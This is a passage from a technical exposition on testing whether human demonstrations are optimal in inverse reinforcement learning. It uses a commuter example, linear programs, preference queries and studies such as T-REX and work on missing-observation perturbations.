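| What she prefers | What it implies | Weights that also make C optimal |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | $w_1 > w_2$ | (−1, −2) |
| (1,3) to (2,1) | $2w_2 > w_1$ | (−5, −2) |
| Both of these | $w_2 > 0$ | None |
| (3,3) to (2,2) | $w_1 + w_2 > 0$ | None |

Her first two answers are consistent, since the weights $(3,2)$ agree with both. The conflict appears only when the analyst assumes that $C$ was optimal. This is a joint refutation, which, unlike a direct one, depends on the reward class. The commuter's remark about the 50-minute and 65-minute drives works the same way, because it puts her penalty for a jam below 15 minutes, while her driving is optimal only if the penalty is at least 20.

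For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with no restriction on the weights, every joint refutation hides a direct one. Suppose she prefers $x_i$ to $y_i$ in each of several comparisons, and her policy has feature expectations $\mu$. By a standard result on linear inequalities, her answers are incompatible with optimality exactly when there are non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, a number $t\ge 0$ and an available policy with feature expectations $\mu'$ such that

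$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(x_i-y_i) = t\,(\mu'-\mu).$$

In other words, the improvements she has endorsed add up to a step from her own policy to another she could have followed. For example, the step from $(2,2)$ to $(3,3)$ is the same as the step from $C$ to a coin toss between $A$ and $B$. If the equation has a solution with $t=0$, her answers contradict one another and show nothing about her behaviour.

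The analyst can then ask her about the hidden alternative. If she says she prefers $C$ to the coin toss, one of her answers may be wrong, or she may dislike gambling, which a weighted sum of features cannot represent.

### Adding comparisons to the linear program

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, show how to combine both kinds of evidence in one calculation. They represent a recorded trajectory $\tau$ by a vector $\psi_\tau$, whose entry for each state and action is the discounted number of times the trajectory contains it. The return of the trajectory is then $r\cdot\psi_\tau$, and a preference for $\tau_1$ over $\tau_2$ becomes

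$$r\cdot(\psi_{\tau_1}-\psi_{\tau_2}) \ge -\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for unreliable answers. This inequality is linear in the reward, so it can join the conditions for optimality without making the problem harder in kind.

With a tolerance of zero, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every comparison. Kim and colleagues rule out this reward by requiring the preferred trajectory to score higher by at least some positive amount $\delta$. They warn that the program may then have no solution, and advise choosing the tolerances so that a solution exists. That is sensible for someone who needs a usable reward, but it would hide the lack of a solution, which is what a tester is looking for.

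A tester can avoid picking $\delta$ by letting the program find the largest one:

$$\max_{r,\,v,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad r\cdot(\psi_{\text{preferred}}-\psi_{\text{other}}) \ge \delta \ \text{ for every comparison},$$

together with the optimality conditions on $r$ and $v$ from the earlier linear program and the limits $-1\le r\le 1$. If the class contains small multiples of each of its rewards, a positive maximum means that some reward fits all the answers and makes the policy optimal. A maximum of zero is a joint refutation. The analyst should also solve the program without the optimality conditions, because if the maximum is still zero, the answers are inconsistent with one another.

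Comparisons also provide a natural unit for measuring how far the policy falls short. If the analyst sets the value of moving from $(2,2)$ to $(3,3)$ at 1, the weights sum to 1 and the smallest possible gap for $C$ is 1. By choosing $C$, the person therefore gives up at least as much as she would gain from that move. The commuter's remark similarly implies that she loses more than one minute on each trip.

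A constant positive reward makes every policy optimal, but it also gives longer trajectories higher returns, so it can explain a preference for a longer trajectory over a shorter one. Comparing trajectories of equal length avoids this problem.

Passing the combined test means little if the reward class is flexible and the comparisons are few. Kim and colleagues give a bound on how often a reward that fits every recorded comparison will fail on a new one. With 100 comparisons and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 12 per cent. But their proof applies to a reward fixed in advance, whereas the analyst picks the reward because it fits. A reward with 1,000 free values could probably fit 100 random answers, and it would then predict new answers no better than a coin toss. Testing the reward on comparisons kept out of the program is a fairer check.

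In the simulations, with ten states, two actions and 200 runs for each sample size, adding comparisons to demonstrations led to more accurate policies, and graded judgements helped more than simple choices. The simulations used the same true reward to generate the demonstrations and the comparisons, so they did not include the kind of conflict between the two that a tester wants to detect.

### Choosing the next question

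Let $K$ be the set of weights $w$ that make the demonstrated policy optimal and fit all the answers so far. Before asking whether the person prefers $x$ to $y$, the analyst can solve two linear programs to find the largest and smallest values of $w\cdot(x-y)$ over a normalised version of $K$.

If the largest value is zero or less, no reward in $K$ is consistent with a strict preference for $x$, so that answer would refute optimality. If the smallest value is zero or more, a strict preference for $y$ would refute it. If the two values have opposite signs, neither answer would refute optimality on its own, but either would shrink $K$.

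The analyst should therefore consider questions to which every reward in $K$ implies the same answer, and ask the one that the person is most likely to answer differently if her behaviour is suboptimal. Suppose the analyst suspects that the person who chose $C$ likes both features. If she does, she will prefer $(3,3)$ to $(2,2)$, but she will prefer $(5,1)$ to $(2,2)$ only if $3w_1>w_2$, which holds for about 80 per cent of the directions in which both weights are positive. Her answer to either question could refute optimality, but her answer to the first is more likely to.

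When no decisive question looks promising, asking one that divides $K$ can make another question decisive. At the start, the choice between $(1,3)$ and $(2,1)$ is not decisive. Once she says she prefers $A$ to $B$, every remaining reward favours $(2,1)$, so a preference for $(1,3)$ would complete the refutation.

This differs from the usual way of choosing questions. Bıyık and colleagues start from demonstrations and then choose comparisons to learn as much as possible about the reward, which favours questions whose answers the demonstrations leave uncertain. If the analyst assumes the demonstrations are optimal, the answers to questions that could expose suboptimal behaviour seem known already, so this kind of method would give no reason to ask them.

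They also point out that a person has to be able to answer the question. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour splits the range from 20 to 30 in half, but a person cannot tell the two speeds apart. Their method therefore allows for the person's uncertainty about her answer. It also stops asking when the expected benefit of another question no longer justifies asking it.

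An indirect question can be easier to answer than a direct one. With a $\beta$ of 0.25 per minute, a commuter who cares only about minutes will choose the motorway over the back road, which takes four minutes longer, in 73 per cent of her answers, the same rate as in her driving. If she is asked to choose between a 50-minute drive with a jam and a clear 65-minute drive, the difference is 15 minutes, and she will choose the shorter one 98 per cent of the time. However, the reward class may fit poorly when differences are very large, because someone who likes a little of each feature may not want thirty times as much.

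In principle, Ng and Russell's inequalities give a complete list of questions for testing whether a person's policy is optimal. With ten states, three actions and a deterministic policy, the analyst could ask her 20 questions, each about departing from her policy once, in one state, and then returning to it. Reliable answers to all 20 would be enough, but few people could judge the long-run consequences of a single unusual action.

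### Luck and regret

Suppose the commuter has a penalty of 25 minutes per jam. The motorway then counts as 31 minutes on average, so the back road is her best choice. Yet on four mornings out of five, she could see from the traffic report that the motorway was clear and truthfully say she would rather have had that 20-minute drive, even though she was right not to risk a jam.

Her remark causes no trouble if the analyst enters it in the linear program as a comparison of two trips, because every reward in her class ranks a clear 20-minute trip above a clear 30-minute one. The false refutation arises when the analyst treats the lucky trip as a policy. To learn whether she made a mistake, the analyst has to ask about the whole gamble, including the one morning in five when the motorway jams.

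The same distinction applies to regret. "I wish I had taken the motorway" may mean only that the motorway turned out to be clear. "Knowing only what I knew then, I should have taken the motorway" is a judgement about the decision and can directly refute optimality. Counting regrets does not separate the two kinds. The commuter with a penalty of 25 could regret the outcome on 80 per cent of mornings while making the best choice on all of them, because the rare jam would hurt her much more than the loss on an ordinary day.

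Using regret as evidence relies on Armstrong's normative assumption that the regret people express reflects what they value. Suppose a diversion randomly sends the commuter down either the motorway or the other road. Afterwards she says she is pleased if she got the motorway and annoyed if she did not. On Armstrong's assumption, she prefers the motorway.

The assumption does not by itself show that she plans well. She may have wanted to hide her preference and failed completely because she always does the opposite of what would serve her. Her choices when both roads are open help to settle this. If she usually takes the motorway, the simplest explanation is that she wants it and acts sensibly. If she takes the back road, the assumption implies that taking it is a mistake.

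People also express feelings they do not have. Someone may praise a present because her grandmother is in the room. An analyst who relies on regret therefore needs a theory of when people are sincere, and a theory that covers every exception may be nearly as hard to find as the preferences themselves. Asking people which of their regrets they meant can help, but the analyst must then also assume that they answer this question sincerely.

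### How much to trust the answers

Suppose a person's answers are right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. Each answer in favour of $(3,3)$ then multiplies the odds that she prefers it by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If the analyst starts with even odds, five such answers in a row give odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1.

A shared bias changes this completely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something about the question, such as its wording, makes her choose $(3,3)$ every time regardless of what she wants. The odds after five agreeing answers are then

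$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9\times 0.8^5}{0.1+0.9\times 0.2^5} \approx 3.9,$$

or about 4 to 1. Asking again makes matters worse. The odds peak at about 5 to 1 after three answers and then fall, because a long unbroken run is more likely to come from the bias than from someone who errs one time in five. If each question instead has its own separate 10 per cent chance of such a bias, five agreeing answers give about 215 to 1. It therefore pays to vary the wording, the order of the options and the examples, as long as every version tests the same conflict.

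Real answers can be right less than 80 per cent of the time. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, paid online workers to watch pairs of Atari videos and say which player did better. They collected six judgements of each pair, used the most common answer and dropped ties. The resulting labels were correct for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. If each worker had independently been right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would have been right for about 98 per cent of the pairs without a tie. So either the workers were individually much less accurate, or they tended to make the same mistakes.

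Long questionnaires can also make an optimal person look suboptimal. If she answers each of 20 decisive questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one answer appears to refute optimality is 64 per cent. The chance of four or more such answers is under 2 per cent, so an analyst who wants a false alarm rate below 5 per cent should require at least four before rejecting optimality. A linear program with no tolerance reports a refutation after a single error. It is better to find the smallest number of answers that must be discarded to make the program feasible, and compare it with the expected number of errors.

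### Rankings and queries after demonstrations

A strict ranking of just twelve trajectories gives 66 pairwise comparisons, and any unequal pair rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, as Brown and colleagues point out. A person's ranking of her own demonstrations can also directly refute the assumption that they were all optimal. If two of them began in the same state and chance played no part, the one she ranks lower was suboptimal.

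Brown and colleagues assumed the demonstrations were suboptimal and tried to learn from that. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give higher-ranked trajectories a higher total reward, treating the ranking as a set of noisy-rational comparisons. A second program then learns to maximise that reward. In 2019, they tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs, ranked by their true scores.

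T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and scored more than twice as high in four of them. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored nothing, while the best demonstration scored over 13,000. When the online workers' judgements replaced the true ranking, it still beat the demonstrator in five games. In a separate robot simulation, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of the pairs.

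These results show that a ranking can contain information about a goal the demonstrator fails to achieve. But a high score does not prove that the inferred reward was right. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true scores poorly, and the program scored highly by finding a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained.

Rankings also have limits as evidence about the reward. Kim and colleagues (2026) note that ranking methods do not apply when there are no strict preferences, for instance when two demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks. They also construct datasets where the ranking leaves out how large the differences between demonstrators are, and a standard ranking-based estimate stays wrong by at least a fixed amount. On the same datasets, their method gets arbitrarily close to the truth by using a known limit on each demonstrator's gap from optimal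 performance.

One version of Kim and colleagues' 2024 method uses ratings to capture the size of a preference as well as its direction. It accepts a rating from −1 to 1 and requires the difference in return to be at least some constant times the size of the rating. If the constant is too large, the program has no solution even when the person behaves optimally and answers honestly. A tester can use just the order of the ratings, unless there is good reason to think that the person uses the scale evenly.

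Bıyık and colleagues combine demonstrations and comparisons in a Bayesian model. The demonstrations set the initial probability of each reward, assuming a noisily rational demonstrator, and each answer to a comparison question then updates it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first is the most efficient order. The model is difficult to use for testing optimality because it can update on answers that conflict with the demonstrations without any sign of the conflict in its output.

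Suppose the commuter's penalty per jam is either 10 minutes or 30, the two are equally likely at first, and $\beta$ is 0.25 per minute. Ten mornings on the back road favour 30 by 148 to 1. She then says that she prefers the 50-minute drive with a jam to the clear 65-minute drive, which favours 10 by 34 to 1. Together, her driving and her answer give the 30-minute penalty a probability of 81 per cent. That figure alone doesn't reveal that the two conflict, which is evident from the probability of only 3 per cent that the model gave her answer before she spoke. The analyst should therefore record how probable the model found each answer before updating on it, or fit the model to the driving and the answers separately and compare the results.

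Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also use a Bayesian model, but despite the title they do not ask the demonstrator any questions. They infer the reward and the inverse temperature together from behaviour. In simulated mazes and random environments, policies derived from the inferred rewards consistently outperformed the demonstrators, as measured by the demonstrators' own reward functions. This shows that a model can correct for random error without preference information. But the simulated demonstrators made only the kind of error that the model assumes, so the experiments do not show that it could detect a false belief about jams.

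### When the behaviour and the answers disagree

When a person's driving conflicts with their answer about what they prefer, the analyst needs a reason to conclude that the driving, the answer or the model is at fault. Economists have long debated a version of this problem, because they traditionally judge what is good for people by what people choose.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the distribution of relevant consequences, so a choice is not a mistake just because bad luck makes it turn out badly. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they question the assumption that people are always perfectly rational. They argue that choices can reveal both people's preferences and their failures to act on them, if the analyst adds suitable assumptions about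 how people go wrong.

Suppose the commuter accepts a bet that wins her 10 euros if the motorway jams tomorrow and loses her 10 if it does not. If she bets only to make money, she must think that the chance of a jam is at least one in two. The true chance is one in five, so the bet loses her 6 euros on average. Her belief is enough to explain why she takes the back road, even if she does not mind jams at all. The analyst now has a reason to think that her choice of route is suboptimal. But this conclusion depends on assuming that her error is a false belief and that the bet measures that belief.

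Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, are more reluctant to overrule a choice. They extend the traditional approach to people who choose inconsistently, but still give priority to what a person would choose for herself over what someone else would choose for her. Bernheim later explained that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice rather than well-being or underlying objectives, and argued that measuring well-being raises serious conceptual difficulties.

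Roughly, their rule is that one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the commuter takes the back road when she drives but picks the motorway when the analyst makes a real offer based on a written description, neither road is better by this rule. To rank them, the analyst would have to justify setting one of the choices aside, perhaps by showing that she was misinformed when she made it. The approach also needs a criterion for which choices count, and an answer to a hypothetical question may not.

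An analyst who follows Kőszegi and Rabin may mistake an unusual taste for an error, while one who follows Bernheim and Rangel may be unable to call a real error a mistake. Testing optimality seems to require something like Kőszegi and Rabin's approach, because a policy is suboptimal only relative to the person's underlying reward. An analyst who doesn't assume an underlying objective can find that the person's choices are inconsistent but can't tell which of them were mistakes.

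People may be able to judge for themselves whether their behaviour was suboptimal. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. People could reconsider choices that broke a principle they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the principle, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes.

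An analyst could likewise show the commuter her route, her answer and the true frequency of jams. If she says she had no idea the motorway was so reliable, her choice of route was probably the mistake. If she says she had forgotten how much she hates sitting in traffic, her answer was probably wrong. She may say whatever she thinks the analyst wants to hear, so it would be better to see whether she changes her route.

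She may also be working out her preference for the first time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are not basic facts about people, who construct them from their reasons and values. If so, her considered verdict might be the best guide to what she should do tomorrow and still not describe any reward she had last week. It would then be a good reason to recommend the motorway, but weaker evidence that her past driving was suboptimal by the standards she had at the time.

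## Interpreting a rejection and deciding what to do with the data

When behaviour fails a test of optimality, something is wrong with the assumption that the person optimises, with the reward class, or with the analyst's model of the situation. A commuter who takes the ring road every day may be choosing badly, or she may enjoy the view, or she may know about roadworks that the analyst has missed. The feasible set is empty in all three cases, so to tell them apart the analyst has to look at when the departures from optimal behaviour occur, and often has to collect new evidence. A low β is a similar warning, and it doesn't identify the cause either.

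### Causes and their signs

| Cause | Typical sign | Evidence that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded information | Different actions in the same recorded state, with better results than random variation would give | The missing variable for a sample of cases |
| Missing reward feature | A stable departure that the person defends after seeing the facts | The same trade-off in a new setting |
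| False belief | Choices that do not respond when the true conditions change | Telling the person the facts, or offering a bet on them |
| Still learning | Departures that come early, follow surprising results and die out | The person's history with the task, and a later sample |
| Changed goals | Each period passes alone but the whole record fails | A dated event, or preferences collected before and after it |
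| Systematic bias | Choices that shift with delay, order or wording while the outcomes stay the same | The same choice made in advance or presented differently |
| Pooled demonstrators | Departures that cluster by person | Labels showing who made each choice |

Several of these signs overlap. For example, a false belief and a missing feature can both keep the commuter on the ring road for years. If the analyst tells her that the ring road averages 33 minutes and the motorway 26, and she switches, she probably had the times wrong. If she stays and says she likes the view, it must be worth at least seven minutes a trip to her to explain her choice. She should then accept a five-minute detour for an equally good view on another journey, and she has no reason to take the ring road on winter mornings when it is too dark to see the view. If she refuses the detour and still takes the ring road in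 the dark, the view probably doesn't explain her choice.

Changed goals are easy to confuse with learning. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway for ten mornings and then the back road for ten. No single penalty for jams makes both choices strictly best, but a penalty below 20 minutes fits the first ten mornings and one above 20 fits the rest. If the order were random, the two roads would separate this cleanly about once in 92,000 records, so something changed. A long jam on the tenth morning would suggest that she revised her estimate of the motorway, while a new passenger who gets carsick in slow traffic would suggest a change in what she wants. (Splitting a record makes almost any behaviour easier to fit, so the analyst needs a reason for the date of the split or a correction for having searched for it.)

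Systematic bias can also resemble a change of goal. Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café but ate donuts, could have come to prefer donuts on the way. To find out, the analyst could ask her on another day to book lunch before she leaves home. She will book the donut store if she now prefers donuts, and the café if donuts tempt her only when she is near them.

### Information that only the demonstrator had

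Experts often act on information that the dataset leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Conventional IRL might then conclude that B has the higher reward and that 25 per cent of the doctors act suboptimally.

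Recording which doctor treated each patient would rule out one alternative explanation. If a doctor chooses treatments by blood pressure and sees 20 patients, about five should get A, and the chance that none do is only 0.3 per cent. If a quarter of a hospital's doctors always give A and the rest never do, its data combine two groups of doctors with different habits.

Results can also reveal that a demonstrator has information the analyst lacks. Suppose the commuter takes the back road on one morning in five. If she picks those mornings at random, she averages 26.8 minutes. If she picks them because the radio warns her of a jam, she averages 22, and nobody can average less than 26 in the long run without some warning. With the warnings, she would also never meet a jam on the motorway, whereas a driver without them has only a 0.4 per cent chance of 25 clear motorway trips in a row.

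This check works because the analyst knows from other sources how often the motorway jams. The doctors' records allow no such comparison. Suppose the right treatment cures 90 per cent of patients and the wrong one 50 per cent. Every patient got the right one, so both treatments have a cure rate of 90 per cent in the data, and the analyst cannot see that giving B to everybody would cure only 80 per cent. A randomised trial would show this, and so would blood pressure readings for a sample of the patients.

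### The smallest perturbation that makes the actions look optimal

When nobody can recover the missing variable, Benac and colleagues propose measuring how much information would have to be missing for the experts to be right. They give each trajectory $n$ a set of numbers $z_n$ that stands for whatever the analyst could not see, and solve

$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta}\ \sum_n \|z_n\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\|\le\zeta.$$

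Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded state at step $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the action, $\theta$ contains the parameters of the reward, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch that the analyst will tolerate between the actions and an optimal policy. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is conventional IRL. At the other extreme, $z_n$ could encode the whole list of actions and match them perfectly, so the goal is to find the smallest $z_n$ that keeps the mismatch within $\zeta$.

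"Smallest" has no meaning until the analyst fixes how $z_n$ enters the reward. If the reward contained a term $\phi z_n$ with $\phi$ free, making $\phi$ a thousand times larger would allow $z_n$ to be a thousand times smaller with no effect on behaviour. Benac and colleagues therefore use

$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r_\theta(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,(z_n)_{k,a}.$$

The first term is a reward that all trajectories share. Each $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ equals 1 at $\mu_k$ and fades to zero further away, so each coefficient adds a bonus or penalty for one action in one region of the recorded states. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and it counts once per trajectory, however many decisions the same hidden fact influences.

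Their algorithm has two phases. The first sets every $z_n$ to zero and fits the shared reward to the recorded data, using the soft version of noisy rationality. The second freezes that reward and searches for perturbations that explain the remaining actions, with a penalty on the size of the perturbations. Another penalty keeps the predictions for $z_n=0$ close to those of the first phase, so the fit can improve only through the perturbations. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm enforces the link between rewards and Q-values only approximately, on the transitions in the data.

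In the simplest version of the hospital, with one decision per patient and a single region, the first phase gives B a probability of 75 per cent for every patient. Benac and colleagues fix the temperature at 0.3, which corresponds to a β of about 3.3. Raising the probability of B to 99 per cent for a patient with high blood pressure then takes a perturbation of 1.05, and raising that of A to 99 per cent for a patient with low blood pressure takes 1.71. The average is 1.21. Patients with low blood pressure need the larger perturbation only because there are fewer of them and the shared reward already favours B. Doubling the temperature would double all these perturbations.

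Now suppose blood pressure is irrelevant, B is always better, and the doctors give A to a quarter of their patients by mistake. The data and the perturbations would be the same. The method assumes the demonstrators are experts, so it cannot test whether they are.

Longer records help a little. Suppose each patient is treated ten times in the same recorded state. A doctor responding to a steady but unrecorded blood pressure would give the same treatment all ten times, while a doctor who independently makes mistakes 25 per cent of the time would do that for only 6 per cent of patients. But a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis and sticks to it would also give the same treatment ten times.

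Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of brain tumour treatment, and records of low blood pressure in intensive care.

| Task | What the analyst sees | Actions matched, before and after perturbation | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position only | 67.9% → 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices with one hidden cause | Position only | 59.6% → 98.4% | 1.1 |
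| Navigation, two choices with separate hidden causes | Position only | 59.4% → 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% → 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% → 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% → 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% → 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% → 90.7% | 13.56 |
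| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% → 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the expert goes left or right at certain places depending on a hidden fact that it knows. The percentages refer only to those places. Elsewhere, conventional IRL already matched nearly every action. The perturbations appeared mostly where the hidden fact mattered, and they fell into two groups when there was one hidden fact and four when there were two. Their size depended more on the number of hidden facts than on the number of decisions, since two decisions based on one fact needed no larger perturbations than a single decision did.

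The cancer results follow the same order. When the analyst saw only the time, conventional IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations were near those months. A hospital could use this pattern to decide where to look for missing variables.

The intensive-care data came from 1,684 real stays, with four possible actions each hour: no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. Adding weak predictors to time alone barely changed the measure's average value, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half. So the measure seems to depend on how much useful information is missing, not on how many variables are missing. Benac and colleagues suggest that a large value is a reason to improve data collection or use methods designed for missing variables, and that a small value supports more confidence in later analysis.

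The 90 per cent match in intensive care is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm fits each stay's perturbation to the same actions that it then has to match. With 30 regions and four actions, the method has 120 coefficients for each stay, while the average stay supplied only about 59 decisions, although the penalties push most coefficients towards zero. Benac and colleagues compare the 90 per cent with 50 to 60 per cent for earlier methods, but the comparison is not like-for-like if those methods could not fit a perturbation to each stay. A useful control would be to simulate doctors who see only the recorded variables and make random mistakes, and check how large a perturbation the algorithm finds for them.

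### Exploration looks like error

Someone new to a task has to try actions that turn out to be bad. Suppose a new commuter knows that the motorway averages 26 minutes and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the ring road takes 20 minutes and a 90 per cent chance that it takes 33. She can find out which in one trip. Trying the ring road adds 5.7 minutes to her journey on average, but has a 10 per cent chance of saving six minutes on every later trip, so she should try it if she expects to make ten or more further trips. If it takes 33 minutes, an analyst who leaves her knowledge out of the state will see a seven-minute mistake on her first day, although she made the best choice she could.

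Treating a learner as an expert can prevent an analyst from identifying the true reward. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who learned a five-by-five grid by trial and error. There were 25 possible rewards, so each started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 trajectories, an analyst who assumed the learner's policy was fixed gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent. The earliest trajectories misled the analyst most, which supports the common habit of letting people practise before recording them. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced demonstrator as a learner, was about as harmful.

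An analyst who allows for learning can use changes in behaviour as evidence of what the learner likes. In the simplest example from Giles and Chan, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are swapped. The learner's first choice reveals nothing about her taste. If she gets a banana and repeats the action, she probably likes bananas, and this inference works for any value of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.5$, each action is equally likely to produce either fruit, so an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer one action, and her choices provide no evidence of her taste.

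To apply this idea in general, the analyst simulates the learner under each candidate reward, works out what the learner would have concluded from her experience so far, and checks how well that predicts her next action. In an environment where four different rewards lead to the same fixed policy, 500 trajectories from a learner with a β of 5 identified the true reward almost with certainty, while a demonstrator with a fixed policy revealed nothing about which of the four was true. On the grid, learners were more informative than fixed demonstrators when β was 2 and less informative when it was 10. In small random environments, each of the learner's trajectories revealed less than an expert's, but together they revealed more, because a learner reacts to many different experiences while an expert keeps demonstrating the same policy.

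The analyst does not need to know the exact learning rule. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, from 0 to 1, that sets how far the learner relies on the total she collected rather than on her running estimates. When the true value was 0.5, an analyst who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent. The learners were all simulated, and real people may learn in ways that no value of this parameter approximates.

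The analyst in those experiments saw what happened to the learner. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, ask what an observer can infer from the choices alone. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Many good strategies choose at random, favouring options that might be the best given what the learner knows. Petriconi and colleagues study strategies in which the probability of choosing option $a$ is

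$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate of the payoff, $\sigma_a$ is her uncertainty about it, $v$ is a known increasing function, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The uncertainty depends on how often she has tried each option, on her initial uncertainty and on the noise in the payoffs, so an observer who knows the last two can calculate it. Inverting $v$ then gives $\mu_a-\kappa$ for each option, and $\kappa$ cancels when the observer subtracts one option from another. What remains is how much better the learner believes one option to be.

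Suppose $v$ is the normal distribution function and the commuter's uncertainty about each of two roads is two minutes. If she takes the motorway with probability 73 per cent, she believes it is about 2.5 minutes faster. A probability of 99 per cent would imply 9.3 minutes and one of 99.9 per cent would imply 12.4, so an error of less than one percentage point can change the inferred difference by three minutes. Near 50 per cent, the same error changes it by less than a tenth of a minute. If she always takes one road, the observer cannot tell how much worse she thinks the other is.

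Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only those choices for which both the chosen option and the learner's most frequent option have a reasonable probability. In their simulations with four options, the share of such choices fell towards zero as the learners settled. The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, because a single choice does not reveal them. If the learner updates her beliefs only after every few hundred choices, the observer can estimate them from how often she chose each option between updates.

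The recovered gaps describe beliefs, which may be false. If a commuter met jams on her first two motorway trips and never took the motorway again, inverting her choices would correctly show that she thought it slow, but not how long it really takes. Recovering the true payoffs is harder because a good learner soon tries poor options only rarely. The number of times she tries them grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a record of a million choices may contain only about twice as many such trials as a record of a thousand.

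### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

An analyst who knows that the demonstrators make mistakes, and roughly how costly the mistakes are, can replace optimality with a weaker condition. Kim and colleagues declare a gap $\varepsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, whose occupancy measure is $d^k$. A reward $r$ remains feasible if some function $v$ satisfies the inequalities of the linear program for a known policy, together with

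$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-r\cdot d^k\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k.$$

Each demonstrator adds one linear constraint, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. A new demonstrator shrinks this set exactly when the declared gap is smaller than the largest gap for that person's behaviour under any reward still in the set.

Suboptimal behaviour can still reveal the best choice if the analyst knows how suboptimal it could be. For example, a driver takes the ring road every day, and the analyst knows that by her own standards it is at most seven minutes worse than the best route. In the class of rewards that counts minutes and a penalty $c$ per jam, the motorway is seven minutes better than the ring road whatever $c$ is, and the back road is better than the ring road by $3+0.2c$. Since no route can be more than seven minutes better, $c$ cannot exceed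 20. The motorway is the best road for exactly those values of $c$, so the analyst has identified the best road without seeing anybody take it. If the declared gap is eight minutes instead, $c$ can be as high as 25, and the motorway could be up to one minute worse than the back road.

Kim and colleagues prove two general results of this sort, assuming in both that the declared gaps are large enough to keep the true reward in the set.

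The first result applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves much like an optimal policy. Under every remaining reward, the optimal policy's gap is at most the distance between its occupancy measure and that of the weighted average, plus the same weighted average of the declared gaps. The second result applies when the demonstrators are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's constraint, and the relevant declared gaps are nearly exact. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal. If the gaps are exact to within $\delta$, the optimal policy has a gap of at most $\delta$ under every remaining reward, just as one extra minute in the ring-road driver's declared gap allowed an error of one minute.

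Kim and colleagues tried the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Demonstrators used the shortcuts they knew and otherwise took the best route without shortcuts. The researchers picked the reward from the feasible set that made the demonstrators do best relative to a poor baseline policy. The comparison method fitted the soft version of noisy rationality, with a fixed β, to all the demonstrations.

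| Demonstrators | Gap of the optimal policy, feasible sets | Gap of the optimal policy, soft model |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge: first demonstrator only | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing knowledge: all 20, the last knowing every shortcut | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One different shortcut each: first demonstrator only | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One different shortcut each: all 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most, since no demonstrator there was near optimal. The soft model barely improved because it treats frequent behaviour as evidence of reward, even when that behaviour is a common mistake. Kim and colleagues prove that enough demonstrators who always take the worse of two actions can outweigh one who nearly always takes the better one. In their own method, repeating a loose constraint a hundred times has no effect.

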